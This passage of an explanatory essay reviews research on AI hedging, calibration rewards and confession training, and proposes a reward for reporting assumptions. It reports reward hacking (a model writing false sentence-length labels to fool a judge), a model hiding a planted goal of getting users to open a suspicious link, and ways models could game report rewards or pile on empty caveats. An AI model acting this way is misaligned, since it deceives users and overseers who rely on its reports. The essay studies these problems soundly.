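Hedges can make readers more careful, but the wording matters. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people looked up medical information with a fictional AI system. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

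More detailed information about uncertainty isn't always better. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for reasoning steps made them check outside sources less, but none of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps marking a few doubtful parts makes the rest look verified. If so, a list of assumptions could also give false reassurance about the ones it leaves out.

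Readers may also learn to ignore hedges they see often. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Hedges are more common in Japanese, and GPT-4o, when prompted to express its certainty, used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers and about 4 per cent of its English ones. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount hedges in Japanese because they expect them, though politeness conventions could also play a part. If they are right, a model that hedges everything will lead readers to discount the hedges that carry information.

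Standard disclaimers may be even weaker, but the evidence is thin. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people about short texts on finance, medicine and AI. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured much. Some participants also took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

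These studies are about general doubt. A specific assumption such as "I'm assuming you have a car" may work better than "this may be inaccurate", because readers can check it against what they know.

### Penalizing hedge words

An obvious way to remove empty caveats is to penalize the words that models use for them. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this in training a model to describe images. A program counts phrases from a fixed list, including "possibly", "seems", "about" and "hard to tell". The model may use one for every 90 words without penalty, and the reward R then shrinks with each extra one:

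R × exp(−0.1 × number of extra hedges)

Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so a 180-word description with five hedges, which is three too many, keeps 74 per cent of its reward. The model used 0.89 listed phrases per 100 words with the penalty and 1.75 without it.

The penalty applies equally to informative hedges. "About 40 people" is a better description of a crowd than "40 people" if the picture is too blurred for an exact count. In an earlier step, the judge model accepts ambiguity when the image is unclear, but the word count doesn't take this into account. The paper doesn't measure how many informative hedges disappeared. With the penalty, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per description and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. These differences are small for a test of 160 images, but they are consistent with a model that sometimes leaves out a doubtful detail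 instead of hedging it.

This effect was larger when a judge gave each description a single overall score. The model made fewer false claims, largely by writing shorter descriptions that left out more. As in the example of the 1,000 assumptions, the easiest way to avoid mistakes was to say less.

A word list is also easy to evade. The paper acknowledges that a model could learn to hedge in ways the program doesn't detect. A list would be even less useful for judging stated assumptions, because "I'm assuming you have a car" is worded the same whether it introduces a driving plan, which depends on the assumption, or a walking tour, which doesn't.

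### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues choose each hedge by checking how consistently the model gives the same answer. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creates training examples in five steps:

1. The model answers a question, with its usual randomness.
2. A program splits the answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step for their short answers, nearly all of which made one claim.
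3. Another model compares each claim with the model's other answers to the same question. The claim's confidence is the share that don't contradict it.
4. A table converts this share into words. For example, 0.40 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.70 "likely", and anything above 0.90 "certain".
5. A language model works the hedge into the claim, or a program adds it as a separate sentence.

The researchers produced ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and hedged the claims in an answer according to how many of the other nine agreed. If six of the nine agreed that a castle opens on Saturdays, they wrote in the training example that it is likely to be open. They trained three small models on the hedged answers, and the trained models can hedge without answering the same question several times. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training each model took about two and a half, on a single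 high-end processor.

Training raised the models' scores on cMFG, a measure of faithful hedging, from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was worked into the claim. Asking the untrained models to express uncertainty gave only 0.55 to 0.59. One model's gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The scores alone can't rule out empty hedging, because a model that calls every claim fifty-fifty can score 0.75. But the trained models' hedges vary. One model wrote that Woody Allen very likely directed *Anything Else* and that Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to have directed *Two of Us*. The second answer sounds odd, but it shows that the model has no good answer.

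A model could hedge correctly without basing the hedges on its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. They add that out-of-date training examples may teach the model to express doubt about facts it has learned.

The method also can't expose a guess that the model makes every time, such as the car in the Highland plan. To find such a guess, the developer has to change the request.

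### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add such a rule, the Brier score, to the usual reward for correct answers:

r = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

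E[r] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, and the first grows with that chance. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Suppose a model's claims about opening hours have a 90 per cent chance of being right. The model receives an average reward of 0.81 if it states 90 per cent confidence, but only 0.65 if it cautiously states 50 per cent. For a claim with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60 per cent and 0.20 if it states 100 per cent. This reward discourages both unnecessary caution and overconfidence.

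Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. A model that has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and says so, earns 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a rule with bounded scores avoids this problem.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. These are the results on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets:

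| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The Brier score nearly eliminated the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the familiar kind of question, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was more modest. The AUROC of 0.69 was slightly below the 0.72 from the word probabilities of the model trained only for correctness.

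Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that is algebraically the same and reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. This reward has an explicit charge for unnecessary warnings:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

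A marker lowers the score by 1.5 points if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong. Writing one therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57 per cent (2 / 3.5). Using the marker more than twice also incurs a penalty, because a model could otherwise fill a whole answer with warnings about a single doubt.

After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent across six datasets. Accuracy rose from 18 to 29 per cent, though some of that gain probably came from better formatting. The trained model almost always gave a final answer in the required form, while the untrained model did so only 59 per cent of the time.

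These rewards compare the model's doubts with the truth. To adapt them to assumptions, a developer would compare the model's report with what happens to its answer when the assumption is false.

### Rewarding a separate confession

A model may have an incentive to hide a problem if admitting it lowers the score for its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI used a system message to request a separate report. In it, the model listed the instructions its answer was supposed to follow, assessed whether it had followed each one, and described any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A judge model scored the report for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep the reward for the task and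 earn another for admitting that it cheated.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding honest confessions works because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so cheating is the better strategy for the task. If the judge would accept an honest confession more than half the time and a false denial only half the time, the model still does better by being honest in its report.

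OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted these false counts. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training and eventually reported nearly all of the model's failures.

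Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have left about a fifth of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

Almost all the failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. This is a serious limitation for assumptions, since a model can't confess to guessing about a car if it never detected that it was guessing. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that confession training didn't carry over to false facts because a model can't report an error it doesn't internally represent as one.

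Barak and colleagues also tried using confessions to detect whether factors such as hints had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitoring model did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some. The test didn't suit confessions well, because following a hint may not break any instruction. The researchers also note that a model might answer the form's questions honestly and still omit something nobody thought to ask about.

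It is unclear how much the training improved honesty itself. The model's reports were mostly accurate even before training when nothing had gone wrong. When something had, the trained model was mainly more likely to admit it plainly instead of saying it was unsure. A model that says it is unsure may not be lying, so training may just have made it check its work more thoroughly. That would still be useful, but a better test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its confessions, and would compare the special report with an ordinary follow-up question to see whether separating the report matters.

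In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden goal, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and told it to keep the goal secret. When asked directly, it always denied having such a goal. The researchers then trained it to say honestly, when the user asked, whether an answer had been true. The training used 385 simple factual questions, each once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Afterwards, the model admitted nearly all the hidden goals, and it falsely admitted one in at most 1 per cent of cases where it had none.

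The balanced examples probably helped keep false admissions low, since a model that always confessed would have been wrong half the time. But the hidden goal was written in the model's instructions, and the model was asked about it directly, so it only had to answer truthfully. To report an assumption about a car, a model would also have to notice that it was making one.

OpenAI's confession reward could also encourage empty caveats. The judge scores whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties. None of these criteria penalizes irrelevant uncertainties, so a model might score well by listing as many as it can.

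### A procedure for assumptions

These methods could be combined into a reward for reporting assumptions. The following procedure is a synthesis, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. The model answers a request and then lists its assumptions in a separate report. A second model reads the request and the answer and suggests others.
2. For each assumption, the second model writes a sentence that a user might add to deny it. "I'm assuming you have a car" becomes "I don't have a car."
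3. The model being trained answers the request many times in new conversations, with and without each denial. It also answers with an irrelevant remark added, such as "I have a camera."
4. Each assumption in the model's report earns one point if the denial changes the relevant part of the answer clearly more often than the irrelevant remark does. Otherwise it costs a quarter of a point. Leaving an assumption out earns nothing and costs nothing.
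5. These points affect only the report, and the answer keeps its own reward. The developer repeats the tests as the model changes.

In the example of the 1,000 assumptions, the good reporter would score 16.25 points (40 − 95/4), silence would score 0, and mentioning everything would score −187.5. The penalty needn't be exact, because the good reporter scores highest with any penalty between about 0.012 and 0.42 points. Above that range, silence scores highest. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, mentioning an assumption is worthwhile if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of influencing the answer.

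The model could also state a probability q that the denial would change the answer. With z now equal to 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, and a charge c for each assumption mentioned, the reward could be:

r = z − (q − z)² − c

By the same algebra as before, a model that honestly reports a probability p scores p² − c on average. If the penalty c is 0.04, mentioning an assumption therefore also raises the expected score only when p is above 20 per cent. The reported probability gives the reader an estimate of how much the assumption matters.

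The denial also tests whether the caveat is specific. Nobody can turn "individual circumstances may vary" into a sentence that a particular user might deny, so the model would lose a quarter of a point for including it. When the second model suggests an important assumption that all of the model's own reports miss, a developer can write it into a training example, much as Hase and Potts rewrote chains of thought to mention cues.

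The main drawback is the amount of computation. Testing ten assumptions 20 times each, plus 20 runs of the original request and 20 with the irrelevant remark, takes 240 answers. For 10,000 requests, that is 2.4 million answers in each round of training. Even then, 20 runs would reveal only large effects, because chance alone can shift the difference between two shares by about 30 percentage points. Testing only the assumptions that the model mentions, and a small sample of the others, would take less computation.

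The procedure also has loopholes. A model could earn points for obvious assumptions, such as that the roads to Skye are open, because denying them would change the plan. The developer could reduce this by giving much more weight to denials that real users are likely to make, such as "I don't have a car," than to unlikely ones, such as "all the roads are closed." A model could also earn extra points by splitting one assumption into several, such as that the user has a car, has a driving licence and is willing to drive. To prevent this, the developer could give points only once for each group of assumptions that changes the same part of the plan.

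The model could also change its answers so that its reports earn more reward. For example, if it learned to plan trips that fail whenever a user denies some small detail, it would have more influential assumptions to report. Rewarding answers and reports separately only partly prevents this, because the same parameters produce both. The developer would also have to keep the answers close to those of the original model, as some of the training methods for planted cues do.

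The penalty could also suppress useful warnings. Suppose a model compares driving times with a t-test, and would do so even if the user said that all the trips took place in the same snowy week. Its choice of method doesn't depend on whether the trips are independent, so it would lose a quarter of a point for mentioning independence, even though the result depends on it. The developer could let the model list such requirements separately and score them by whether the result needs them. But every Highland plan needs open roads, so a model could still fill that list with obvious requirements unless it had its own penalty for length.
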